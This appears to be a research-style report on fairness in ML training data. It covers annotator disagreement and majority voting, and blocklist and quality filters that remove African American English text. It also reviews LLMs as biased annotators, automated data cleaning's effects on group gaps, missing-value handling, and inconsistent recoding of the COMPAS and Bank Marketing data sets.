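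Balagopalan and colleagues did not study dialect, but they name Perspective as an example of software that uses factual labels to enforce rules about toxic content. If factual questions make a classifier harsher in borderline cases, and annotators' unfamiliarity with AAE makes more AAE posts borderline, the extra harshness would fall mostly on AAE speakers. None of these studies tested the two effects together.

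### Five annotators and one label

Annotators often disagree about abusive language. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites an agreement score of 46% for HateXplain, a common hate speech data set, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote.

Suppose five annotators read a joke about a minority group. The two who belong to the group call it toxic, and the other three do not. Majority vote labels the joke "not toxic", the same label it gives to text that no one objected to, so a model trained on these labels gets no information about the disagreement. The reverse can happen with dialect. If two AAE speakers find a tweet harmless and three outsiders find it offensive, majority vote labels it "offensive".

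The group would rarely win such a vote. If its members make up a fifth of a large pool of annotators and a developer draws five people at random, the five will include at least one member 67% of the time, but members will be the majority only 6% of the time. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority vote a major source of discrimination because it usually favours the perspective of Western white men.

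Some disagreement between annotators is random, because they get tired, misread a post or click the wrong button. Majority vote cancels out many of these mistakes, but it works badly when annotators disagree systematically. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that it can make labels inconsistent, since two posts containing the same phrase may get opposite labels because different people read them.

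Davani and colleagues built a model that shares most of its structure across annotators but has a separate output for each, so it predicts how every annotator would label a post, including annotators who hadn't seen it. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators.

When the researchers combined the predictions by majority vote, the new model scored 59.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A standard model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The standard model found more of the posts that most annotators had called hateful (69%, against 60%), but its flags were right less often (50%, against 59%). A platform that worries more about missing hate speech than about removing harmless posts could reasonably prefer the standard model. On a second data set, which covered six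 emotions, the new model did better on only two, or four after the researchers removed annotators who had labelled few posts.

The model's clearer advantage is that it can predict disagreement. Davani and colleagues measure disagreement by multiplying the number of "yes" labels by the number of "no" labels and dividing by the square of the total. For the joke, this is (2 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, predicted disagreement averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could send posts with high values to a human moderator.

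A developer who keeps each annotator's view must still decide whose view should count. If the developer takes a majority at the end, the joke is still "not toxic". In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead identify which group a post targets and predict how that group's members would rate it. Their model was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose the makeup of a jury, for instance by reserving a number of seats for women or Black annotators. The system fills the seats with simulated annotators who fit that makeup, repeats this many times and reports the typical verdict.

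| Way of combining the five opinions | Result for the joke |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic |
| Majority vote, with disagreement reported | Not toxic, disagreement 0.24 |
| Ratings of the targeted group only | Toxic |
| Jury with three of five seats for the group | Toxic, if its members agree |

The opinions are the same in every row. Choosing between the rows requires a value judgment, and majority vote involves one too, although developers who use it by default may not notice.

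The last row's condition is important because members of a group often disagree. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to rate web text. The three largely agreed on whether a text had features of AAE. Their agreement was only a little above chance on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to write (0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.02). Two or three annotators therefore cannot represent a whole community. The same caution applies to any label that records an opinion, such as a caseworker's suspicion of fraud.

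### One banned word removes the page

Language model developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains pornography, hate speech, computer code and many copies of privacy policies, so developers filter it. In 2020 researchers released a recipe for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a filtered collection of English pages used to train Google's T5 and other models. One of C4's filters removed a whole page if it contained even one word from a blocklist, a list of banned words.

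Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this step. They report that the list was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. That use is much less demanding, because a search engine loses little by not suggesting "sex", which is on the list. When the list is used to filter web pages, it also removes medical advice and legal documents that contain the word.

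The blocklist cut C4 by about 8%, from 395 million pages to 365 million. The removed pages held 21% of the text, so they were much longer than average, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

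Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues to assign each page to its most likely variety of English.

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Of the pages left after filtering, 97.8% were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

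Later work casts doubt on the exact figures. The dialect model was trained on tweets, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues showed three annotators C4 pages that the model had classed as AAE, and the annotators found no features of the dialect in most of them. The model was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. The annotators found AAE features in only 23% of the pages to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of these pages were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that the model labelled AAE, and the rate for pages actually written in AAE is unknown.

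The direction of the result is more certain. Deas and colleagues also used separate software to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All 17 became less common after the blocklist was applied.

### The case for filtering

A language model imitates its training text, so removing abuse from that text should make the model less likely to produce it. Filters do remove abuse. Deas and colleagues' annotators found inappropriate and stereotyped text more often in the AAE pages from the unfiltered version of C4 than in those from the filtered version. But they still judged 28.9% of the AAE texts that passed the blocklist inappropriate for a model to write. Many of these texts contained banned words with altered spellings or asterisks.

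Removing the filter would also not restore a faithful record of how AAE speakers talk. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in filtered C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were company social media posts imitating the dialect, and many seemed to be machine-written. About 12% of the AAE pages overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on more text like this might learn a caricature of the dialect.

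Removing toxic text from training data also makes a language model worse at recognising toxicity, according to research cited in Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). A developer who wants the model to help moderate a forum may therefore want to keep some abusive text and label it.

### Quality filters

Many developers also remove text they consider poorly written. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended from ordinary web pages. It then used the classifier to select web pages that resembled the first group.

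Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy of this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then compared the scores with conditions at each school and in the area around it. Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban or better-educated areas. Each effect was small after accounting for the others. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the average score, as was a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

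Subject matter had a much greater effect. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter may therefore favour some schools partly because their students write about different subjects and in a more formal style.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the filter selected better text by any independent standard, which might have justified favouring certain writers. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones. Scores for essays from an English proficiency test depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' marks, and Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. The filter measures how closely a text resembles a chosen set of texts, so calling the result "quality"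 means deciding which texts others should resemble.

### Filters in newer training data

Developers have since added many filters that use trained classifiers, and some of these depend directly on annotators' judgements. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Google used Perspective when preparing training data for its Gemini models. The opinions of Perspective's annotators have therefore influenced which documents these widely used models could learn from.

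Deas and colleagues looked for AAE in 12 training collections that were more recent or widely used. The dialect model put its share at between 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered set of educational pages, it was 0.0009%. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to keep white-aligned text than AAE.

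This test has the same weakness as the C4 figures. The researchers chose web pages to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%, but in C4, annotators had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such pages, so some filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. Two of the three filters that favoured AAE used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which makes it harder to blame the choice of reference text alone. A fairer test would compare everyday AAE with everyday white-aligned English. Deas and colleagues ran the filters on transcripts of natural AAE conversation, and 11 of the 16 scored these above AAE tweets and song lyrics, but the researchers had no matching transcripts of white speakers.

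Stranisci and Hardmeier compared text by whom it was about rather than by dialect. They took pages from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, found mentions of people listed in the public database Wikidata, and ran seven filters. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

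| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

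They conclude that filters affect women most, but this is true only of the blocklist and profanity-check. Perspective treated the groups almost equally, and both quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of men. The quality filters also removed far more text, so a developer who combined one with the blocklist could end up with a higher proportion of mentions of women than in the unfiltered pages. Developers therefore have to check each combination of filters to see whether it harms a group's representation.

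Outsiders are increasingly unable to do such checks. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's blocklist because its creators had published their method. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and data sets and found that recent ones usually described their filters vaguely or not at all. The reports for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering for harmful content. Dolma, an open data set, was one exception, and its makers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

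### When a language model is the annotator

Researchers and companies now often use language models to label text because the models are faster and cheaper than crowd workers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts, each in both standard American English and AAE with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

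Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, with an average gap of 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label the AAE versions as expressing anger, by 15 points on average. The largest gap was in professional tone, where "yes" answers were 77 points less common for AAE. One could defend the answers about professional tone as accurate reports of what employers conventionally expect, but the toxicity gap is harder to defend because the two versions contained the same statements.

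Unlike the studies of tweets, this design compares each text with a version of itself that has AAE features, so a real difference in content between dialects cannot explain the result. But the toxicity result rests on only 20 pairs of messages, and because Törnberg added the AAE features systematically, they may be denser than in ordinary writing. Törnberg ran the tests between January and March 2026, and developers have released newer models since then.

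In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. When the clue was dialect instead of a name, all 19 favoured the standard English version, by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors usually look for, so auditors who only swapped names could conclude that a model was fair to Black applicants, or even favoured them.

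Researchers usually check a model's labels by comparing a sample of them with labels from people. This may not reveal a bias against AAE, because human annotators have often shown the same bias, and a model that shared it would agree with them more closely. Matched pairs like Törnberg's avoid this problem because the tester only needs to know that the two versions mean the same thing.

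## Cleaning the records: experiments on missing values, outliers and label errors

Labelled records still have missing values and mistakes. A company that retrains its model every night on new data cannot check each record by hand, so it relies on software that finds and replaces suspicious values. Developers mostly judge this software by whether it makes the model more accurate. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested how it affects the gaps between groups.

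### How the tools find and repair errors

Missing values are easy to find, because a cell is either empty or not. The software fills an empty cell with the column's mean, median or mode (its most common value). In a column of categories, such as occupation, it can instead enter a dummy value, which in effect creates a new category called "unknown".

Outliers are numbers far from the rest. One rule for finding them flags any value more than three standard deviations from the column's mean. Another flags any value that is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the two. If a quarter of applicants earn less than 30 and a quarter earn more than 60, that distance is 30, so the rule flags incomes above 105. An isolation forest works on whole records and flags those that are easiest to separate from the others, in this study 1% of them. The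 software then replaces the outlying numbers with the column's mean, median or mode. None of these rules can distinguish a typing error from an unusual but correct value, so an applicant who really earns 110 may end up with an average income on file.

To find wrong labels, Guha and colleagues used cleanlab, a software library that compares the recorded labels with a simple model's predictions and estimates which labels are mistaken. They then flipped the suspect labels, for example from "bad credit" to "good credit". This can work when mistakes are scattered, but it is unlikely to correct a bias that most of the labels share. If annotators label most tweets in African American English as offensive, a model trained on those labels will make the same prediction, and the software may flag the few correct labels as errors.

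### Five data sets and 26,400 models

Guha and colleagues used five public data sets that are common in fairness research.

| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (older US census data) | 48,844 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Folktables (newer US census data) | 378,817 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | Good credit | Age |
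| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit | Age, sex |
| Heart | 70,000 | Heart disease | Sex, age |

They tested three types of model: logistic regression, nearest neighbours and gradient-boosted decision trees. For each combination of data set, error type, repair and model type, they drew a sample of up to 15,000 records, split it randomly into training and test records, and trained five models. They did this 20 times, which gave 100 models per combination and 26,400 in total. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They ran the whole study twice and got the same results.

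In this study, a positive prediction is always the one that benefits the person, such as "good credit" or priority for treatment. Guha and colleagues measured the gaps between groups in true positive rates, precision and selection rates. The gap in true positive rates matters most to applicants, because it compares how often deserving people get the benefit. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, matters more to a bank that wants its loans repaid.

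For outliers and label errors, the experiments compared each repair with leaving the data unchanged. Most models cannot use a record with an empty cell, so for missing values the comparison model was trained only on complete records. The results for missing values therefore show how filling in blanks compares with deleting the records of people with missing data.

### Whose records the tools flagged

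Guha and colleagues first checked whether disadvantaged groups had worse data. In four of six comparisons, the disadvantaged group had more records with missing values. Results for outliers were mixed and depended heavily on the detection rule. Suspected label errors were usually more common in the advantaged group. Some detection tools flagged a great deal of data, in one case 51% of a group's records.

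This may mean that errors other than blanks are spread fairly evenly, or that the software misses errors in smaller groups because it learns what is normal mainly from the majority. Guha and colleagues could not tell which, since nobody has a corrected version of these data sets to compare with. Missing values are the only type of error that software can detect with certainty, and also the only type for which they found a consistent disadvantage.

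Groups with equal rates of label errors can still differ in the kind of error. In the heart data, 57.7% of the advantaged group's suspected label errors were favourable labels that should have been unfavourable, compared with 52.2% for the disadvantaged group. If the software is right, the mistakes in the original records helped the advantaged group slightly more.

### What cleaning did to the gaps

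The next table shows how often each repair changed the gap between two groups defined by a single characteristic, such as men and women. For each measure, there were 108 combinations for missing values, 189 for outliers and 21 for label errors.

| Repair | Gap measured | Gap grew | No significant change | Gap shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | True positive rate | 37.0% | 48.1% | 14.8% |
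| Missing values | Precision | 22.2% | 47.2% | 30.6% |
| Outliers | True positive rate | 48.7% | 47.6% | 3.7% |
| Outliers | Precision | 23.8% | 61.4% | 14.8% |
| Label errors | True positive rate | 4.8% | 14.3% | 81.0% |
| Label errors | Precision | 47.6% | 19.0% | 33.3% |

Cleaning also tended to widen the gap between groups' selection rates. Filling in missing values widened it in 36.1% of combinations and narrowed it in 24.1%, and repairing labels widened it in more than 75%. Across all repairs and measures, cleaning widened gaps between groups in 25% to 32% of combinations, depending on the type of model, and narrowed them in 14% to 16%.

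A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss much of this. Filling in missing values made the model more accurate in 43.5% of combinations and less accurate in 13%. But in 21 of the 108 combinations, it both improved accuracy and widened the gap in true positive rates. Outlier repair is harder to justify because it reduced accuracy in 47.6% of combinations.

Whether label repair improved fairness depended on the measure. It usually narrowed the gap between groups in true positive rates, which helps deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group, but it often widened the gap in precision. Guha and colleagues attribute this to models trained on repaired labels making more positive predictions, including more undeserved ones for the advantaged group.

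The results also depend on how the groups are defined. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two characteristics, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values narrowed the precision gap in 51.9% of combinations and widened it in 5.6%. It also narrowed the gap in true positive rates slightly more often than it widened it, whereas for groups defined by a single characteristic it widened that gap more often than it narrowed it. The two-characteristic comparisons leave out everyone with one advantage and one disadvantage, such as white women and Black men.

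The percentages count overlapping tests on the same five data sets, and the label results come from one detection method and one repair, so they do not give the odds that a repair will do harm in a new system. They also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, from 2023, Guha and colleagues found that label repair widened the gap in 33% of comparisons and narrowed it in 24%. On the same two measures, true positive rates and precision, the 2024 results work out to 26% widened and 57% narrowed. For outliers, the share of gaps that grew rose from 20% to 36%.

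Guha and colleagues do not explain the difference. They changed some details between versions, such as the age cutoff between the two groups in the German data. The later paper also reports a bug in CleanML, the testing software they had built on, that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed the bug but do not say whether it affected the earlier figures. Both versions support the finding that outlier repair widens gaps more often than it narrows them. The evidence on label repair is much less settled.

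### Three reasons for a blank

Whether it is reasonable to fill in a missing value depends on why it is missing. Statisticians generally classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scheme with job applicants who do not state their salary.

If a clerk loses some of the forms by accident, salaries are missing completely at random, which means the chance that a salary is missing doesn't depend on its value or on anything else about the applicant. If *X* is all the data, including the missing values, and *R* records which values are missing, then P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R*).

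Suppose instead that the form records sex, and that women leave the question blank more often than men because they suspect wage discrimination. The chance of a blank then depends on a recorded fact, so P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R* | *X*obs), where *X*obs is the data the employer can see. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name because the pattern is not random in the everyday sense.

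Lastly, applicants with low salaries may leave the question blank because they hope for a higher offer. The chance of a blank then depends on the missing salary itself, even among applicants whose records are otherwise identical. This is called "missing not at random".

The data can rule out only the first explanation. If 30% of women and 10% of men in a large sample leave the salary blank, the blanks are not completely random. Equal rates would not prove that the blanks were completely random, because they could still depend on salary. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer cannot use the data to distinguish the second explanation from the third. That would require the missing values. The developer needs outside information, such as payroll records or follow-up calls to some of the people who did not answer.

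### Ten missing incomes

Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for loans, and the bank lends to anyone with an income of 45 or more. Each of the 80 people in Group A earns 60, and each of the 20 in Group B earns 30. Ten members of Group B left the income question blank. The mean of the 90 incomes the bank can see is (80 × 60 + 10 × 30) ÷ 90 ≈ 56.7.

| What the bank does | Result for the ten people | Group B's share of the data | What the bank assumes about them |
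|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the overall mean, 56.7 | Approved | 20 of 100 | They earn as much as the average applicant who answered |
| Deletes their rows | No decision | 10 of 90 | The rest of the data can stand in for them |
| Fills in Group B's mean, 30 | Rejected | 20 of 100 | They earn as much as the members of Group B who answered |

Using the overall mean raises Group B's approval rate from zero to 50%, so a check for statistical parity would show an improvement. But the bank would be lending to people whose incomes it had overestimated, and some might be unable to repay. It would also turn down the ten members of Group B who answered honestly and approve the ten who did not answer.

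Deleting the rows cuts Group B from 20% of the data to 11%, so a model trained on the remaining rows has less information about its members. Some researchers go further and delete whole racial groups because they are small. Deletion is also possible only during training. When a loan applicant leaves their income blank, the bank still has to estimate it, ask for it or refuse the application.

Filling in Group B's own mean gives the right answer here, but it requires the bank to use group membership. If the groups are defined by race or sex, a US lender's use of this method would conflict with the ban on scoring systems that consider those characteristics. The bank would also be judging individuals by their group's average. If incomes varied within each group, as is more realistic, it would reject a member of Group B who earned 70 and left the question blank.

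The bank could let the model treat "unknown" as a category instead of estimating the income. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, this was the most successful way to fill in missing categories, narrowing a gap between groups in 35 cases, compared with 18 for the alternative. They suggest it worked because a blank can carry information. In the Folktables data, for instance, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. In the loan example, though, only members of Group B left blanks, so "unknown" would reveal an applicant's group.

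The bank knows only the ten incomes that Group B's members reported, and these would look the same whatever the other ten people earned. Let *m* be the true mean income of those ten. If the bank fills every blank with the same number *c*, the average squared error is:

(*c* − *m*)² + the variance of the ten missing incomes

The variance is the same whatever number the bank picks, so the better choice is the one closer to *m*. The midpoint between 30 and 56.7 is about 43.3. If *m* is below that, Group B's mean is more accurate, and if *m* is above it, the overall mean is. For example, if better-paid members of Group B preferred not to answer and *m* was 50, the group's mean would be off by 20 and the overall mean by 6.7. Jeanselme and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Treating a group separately therefore doesn't always give better estimates for its members, contrary to a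 common intuition.

### In hospitals, who gets tested decides what is missing

In medical records, a test result is often missing because nobody ordered the test. Jeanselme and colleagues describe three reasons this can differ between groups. Some patients have less access to care. Guidelines may be based on research into other kinds of patients. For example, women with heart failure often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain, so guidelines based on men's symptoms may lead to fewer heart scans for women. Doctors also tend to order a test when they already suspect a problem. Jeanselme and colleagues cite research that found that whether a patient had a test was more closely related to the patient's outcome than the result was.

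They examined the effect in MIMIC-III, a widely used set of intensive care records. Their sample contained 36,296 adults and 67 types of laboratory test, and the model used the first day's results to predict who would die within the following week. Patients who died had an average of 7.6 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.7 for those who survived. Women, Black patients and publicly insured patients had fewer orders than other patients. The records do not show why, though differences in illness may be part of the reason.

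Jeanselme and colleagues filled in the missing results in several ways. The model's AUC was 0.745 when they used the mean for all patients and 0.744 when they used separate means for Black and non-Black patients, so a developer comparing overall performance would see no reason to prefer either method. The researchers then supposed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. With the overall mean, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients, but with separate means it missed a larger share. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

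Telling the model which tests were missing improved its predictions, as expected if doctors' decisions to order tests carry information. With a more elaborate method of filling in missing values, this raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.785. The version of this approach that also used group membership had the smallest AUC gap of all the methods between Black and non-Black patients, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients.

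### Deleting or filling in

Researchers disagree about whether it is fairer to delete incomplete records or fill them in. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) favours filling them in because this gives developers a wider range of trade-offs between fairness and performance. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, found that deletion usually produced the smallest fairness gaps. Arif Khan and colleagues (2025) found no method that was best overall. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their experiments.

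| Study | Where the blanks came from | Records used for testing | Deletion compared with filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Already in the data | Blanks filled in | Often smaller gaps in true positive rates, but larger ones in precision |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Researchers created them, at a rate of 50% | Complete | Smaller gaps in most cases |
| Arif Khan and colleagues | Researchers created them, at a rate of 30% | Also had blanks | Less accurate, with similar gaps in most cases |

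Bhatti and colleagues used the Adult dataset, the German credit dataset and the COMPAS records from Florida. They removed values, trained four types of model, and tested them on complete records. This design favours deletion, because the models never have to score anyone with missing values. The high rate of missing values, 50%, probably matters as well. They chose this rate partly to make any effect easier to see. Earlier research they review found that varying the rate between 1% and 10% made no significant difference to fairness.

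The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement. Bhatti and colleagues compared selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, but not precision. Guha and colleagues' results also tend to favour deletion on the two measures that both teams used, selection rates and true positive rates, but they favour filling in missing values on precision. The two studies are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

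Arif Khan and colleagues tested 15 methods of handling missing values on seven data sets with six types of model, in 29,736 runs. Deletion did the most damage in small data sets, lowering the F1 score by as much as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a diabetes data set of 952 people. Most methods left the gap in true positive rates close to that of a model trained on the complete data, so the data set and the type of model mattered more than the method.

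Deletion did reduce the gap in one dataset, a set of bank marketing records. Arif Khan and colleagues had designed the pattern of missing values so that disadvantaged people were more likely to withhold facts that would count against them. Deleting the incomplete rows probably removed some of the group's least favourable records from training. Deletion could instead widen the gap if the people who did not answer were those with good prospects.

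The studies also differ on how much it matters why a value is missing. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the reason has no significant effect, although in their results on the Adult data it did affect the gaps between men and women in selection rates and false positive rates. Arif Khan and colleagues found only weak evidence of an effect. But in Jeanselme and colleagues' simulations, the best method for filling in missing values depended on the reason. Those simulations had a minority of 1,000 people in a population of 101,000, so values estimated from the whole population could fit the minority badly.

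Researchers also disagree about whether records with missing values are fairer. Bhatti and colleagues describe a 2021 study that concluded they were, because it found smaller gaps in selection rates among incomplete records. They object that a gap can be small because few people in either group get a good outcome. One group does twice as well as the other whether the rates are 10% and 5% or 60% and 30%, but the gap is 5 points in the first case and 30 in the second. Arif Khan and colleagues reject the idea that a record can be fair, arguing that fairness is a property of a model's decisions.

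### Choosing a cleaning method

Each of the main cleaning methods widened a fairness gap in some of these experiments, and the best choice varied with the data, the groups and the fairness measure. Guha and colleagues examined 60 combinations of data set, characteristic, error type and fairness measure. In 53 of them, though, at least one method did not widen the gap. In 30, at least one method narrowed it, but only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy.

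Developers therefore have to try several methods and compare the results for each group. They cannot skip some of this work by checking how accurately a method restores the missing values. Arif Khan and colleagues found that five methods differed widely in how evenly they restored the German credit data for different groups, yet all led to a gap in true positive rates of about 2 percentage points. A developer who tries many methods may also pick one that did well by chance, so the comparison is worth repeating on new records.

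According to a review that Jeanselme and colleagues cite, 65% of papers on machine learning in medicine mention missing data, but fewer than 10% state what they assume about it, and only 24% examine how their handling of it affects their conclusions.

The case for automatic outlier repair is the weakest. The quartile rule widened gaps in 41.7% of cases and the standard deviation rule in 28.3%, probably because the quartile rule flags so many correct values. A developer can still correct impossible values, such as an age of 200, without replacing every unusual income. The most reliable way to fill in missing values is often to ask people for them. The bank could phone the ten members of Group B and ask what they earn instead of making assumptions about their incomes.

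## One data set, many versions: how recoding changes fairness findings

Researchers test most new fairness methods on a handful of public data sets and often identify the data by name alone. But two teams that name the same data set may have dropped different people from it, grouped the rest differently or predicted different outcomes. These differences can change which model looks fairest.

### Six racial groups become two

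One of the most popular of these data sets comes from the dispute over COMPAS's predictions of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, the article that began the dispute, ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). It checked who faced new charges over the next two years and published the data. The file has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

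*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* examined how 142 fairness papers published up to mid-2021 had used public data sets. COMPAS appeared in 69 of them, and 59 of those gave enough detail to reconstruct how they had handled race. Among these, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups and one kept all six. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59, most often because the paper kept only Black and white defendants. Only the paper that kept all six groups treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

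Many fairness methods are easier to design and compare with two groups, and results for small groups are unreliable. But removing a small group can hide the problem that a fairness test should find. Suppose a model is meant to identify people who qualify for a benefit. Of those who qualify in the test data, 800 belong to Group A, 180 to Group B and 20 to Group C. The model identifies 70% of the qualifying people in Groups A and B, but only 30% of those in Group C.

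| What the tester does with Group C | True positive rates compared | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it separate | 70%, 70%, 30% | 40 points |
| Merges it with Group B | 70%, 66% | 4 points |
| Drops it | 70%, 70% | 0 points |

The model is the same in every row. The 30% is imprecise because it is based on only 20 people, 6 of whom the model found. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Even 54% is well below 70%, so the tester has good reason to investigate. If Group C had only three qualifying members, the tester could learn very little from the same comparison.

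### A mistake in the two-year file

The COMPAS data also contain a plain mistake, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to about 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they had been scored by 1 April 2014. But its two-year file also included people scored later if they had reoffended, and left out those who had not.

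ProPublica followed people scored after 1 April 2014 for less than two years, but its file includes those who were arrested again and leaves out the rest. As a result, all 998 people in the file with scores from after that date are reoffenders. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216, and the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black defendants, original file | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original file | White defendants, corrected |
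|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added only people who did. So ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Correcting the file slightly weakens this defence, because the gap between the groups widens from 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file for its reply without noticing the mistake.

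A researcher might defend dropping small groups, but keeping the extra reoffenders is a factual mistake, whichever errors the researcher thinks matter more. Papers on other data sets also contain factual mistakes. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* reports that 10 of 22 papers using the German credit data claimed to extract each person's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. Guha and colleagues also compared men and women in the German data when they tested data cleaning, so some of their results may have the same problem.

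Readers often cannot check for such mistakes. In half of the 262 prediction experiments in the review, it was unclear which inputs the model used. Source code was available for only 39% of all the experiments.

### Seven versions of the Bank data

Nine papers in the review used the Bank Marketing data, which describe a Portuguese bank's phone calls to sell long-term deposits. The task is to predict whether a customer will open such a deposit. The papers chose between two versions of the file and treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that used age split customers into two age groups in three different ways. Altogether, the nine papers used seven versions of the data.

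The researchers trained the same 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance, using the F1 score, and by fairness. They compared the rankings across versions using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.747 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness. One model was the second fairest on one version and the second least fair on another.

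Recoding may not be the only reason the fairness rankings were unrelated. Some versions compare age groups and others compare married and single people, and a model that treats the young and old alike may still treat married and single people differently. The average gap between the best and worst models was also smaller for fairness (0.10) than for performance (0.20), so small random changes could more easily reorder the fairness rankings.

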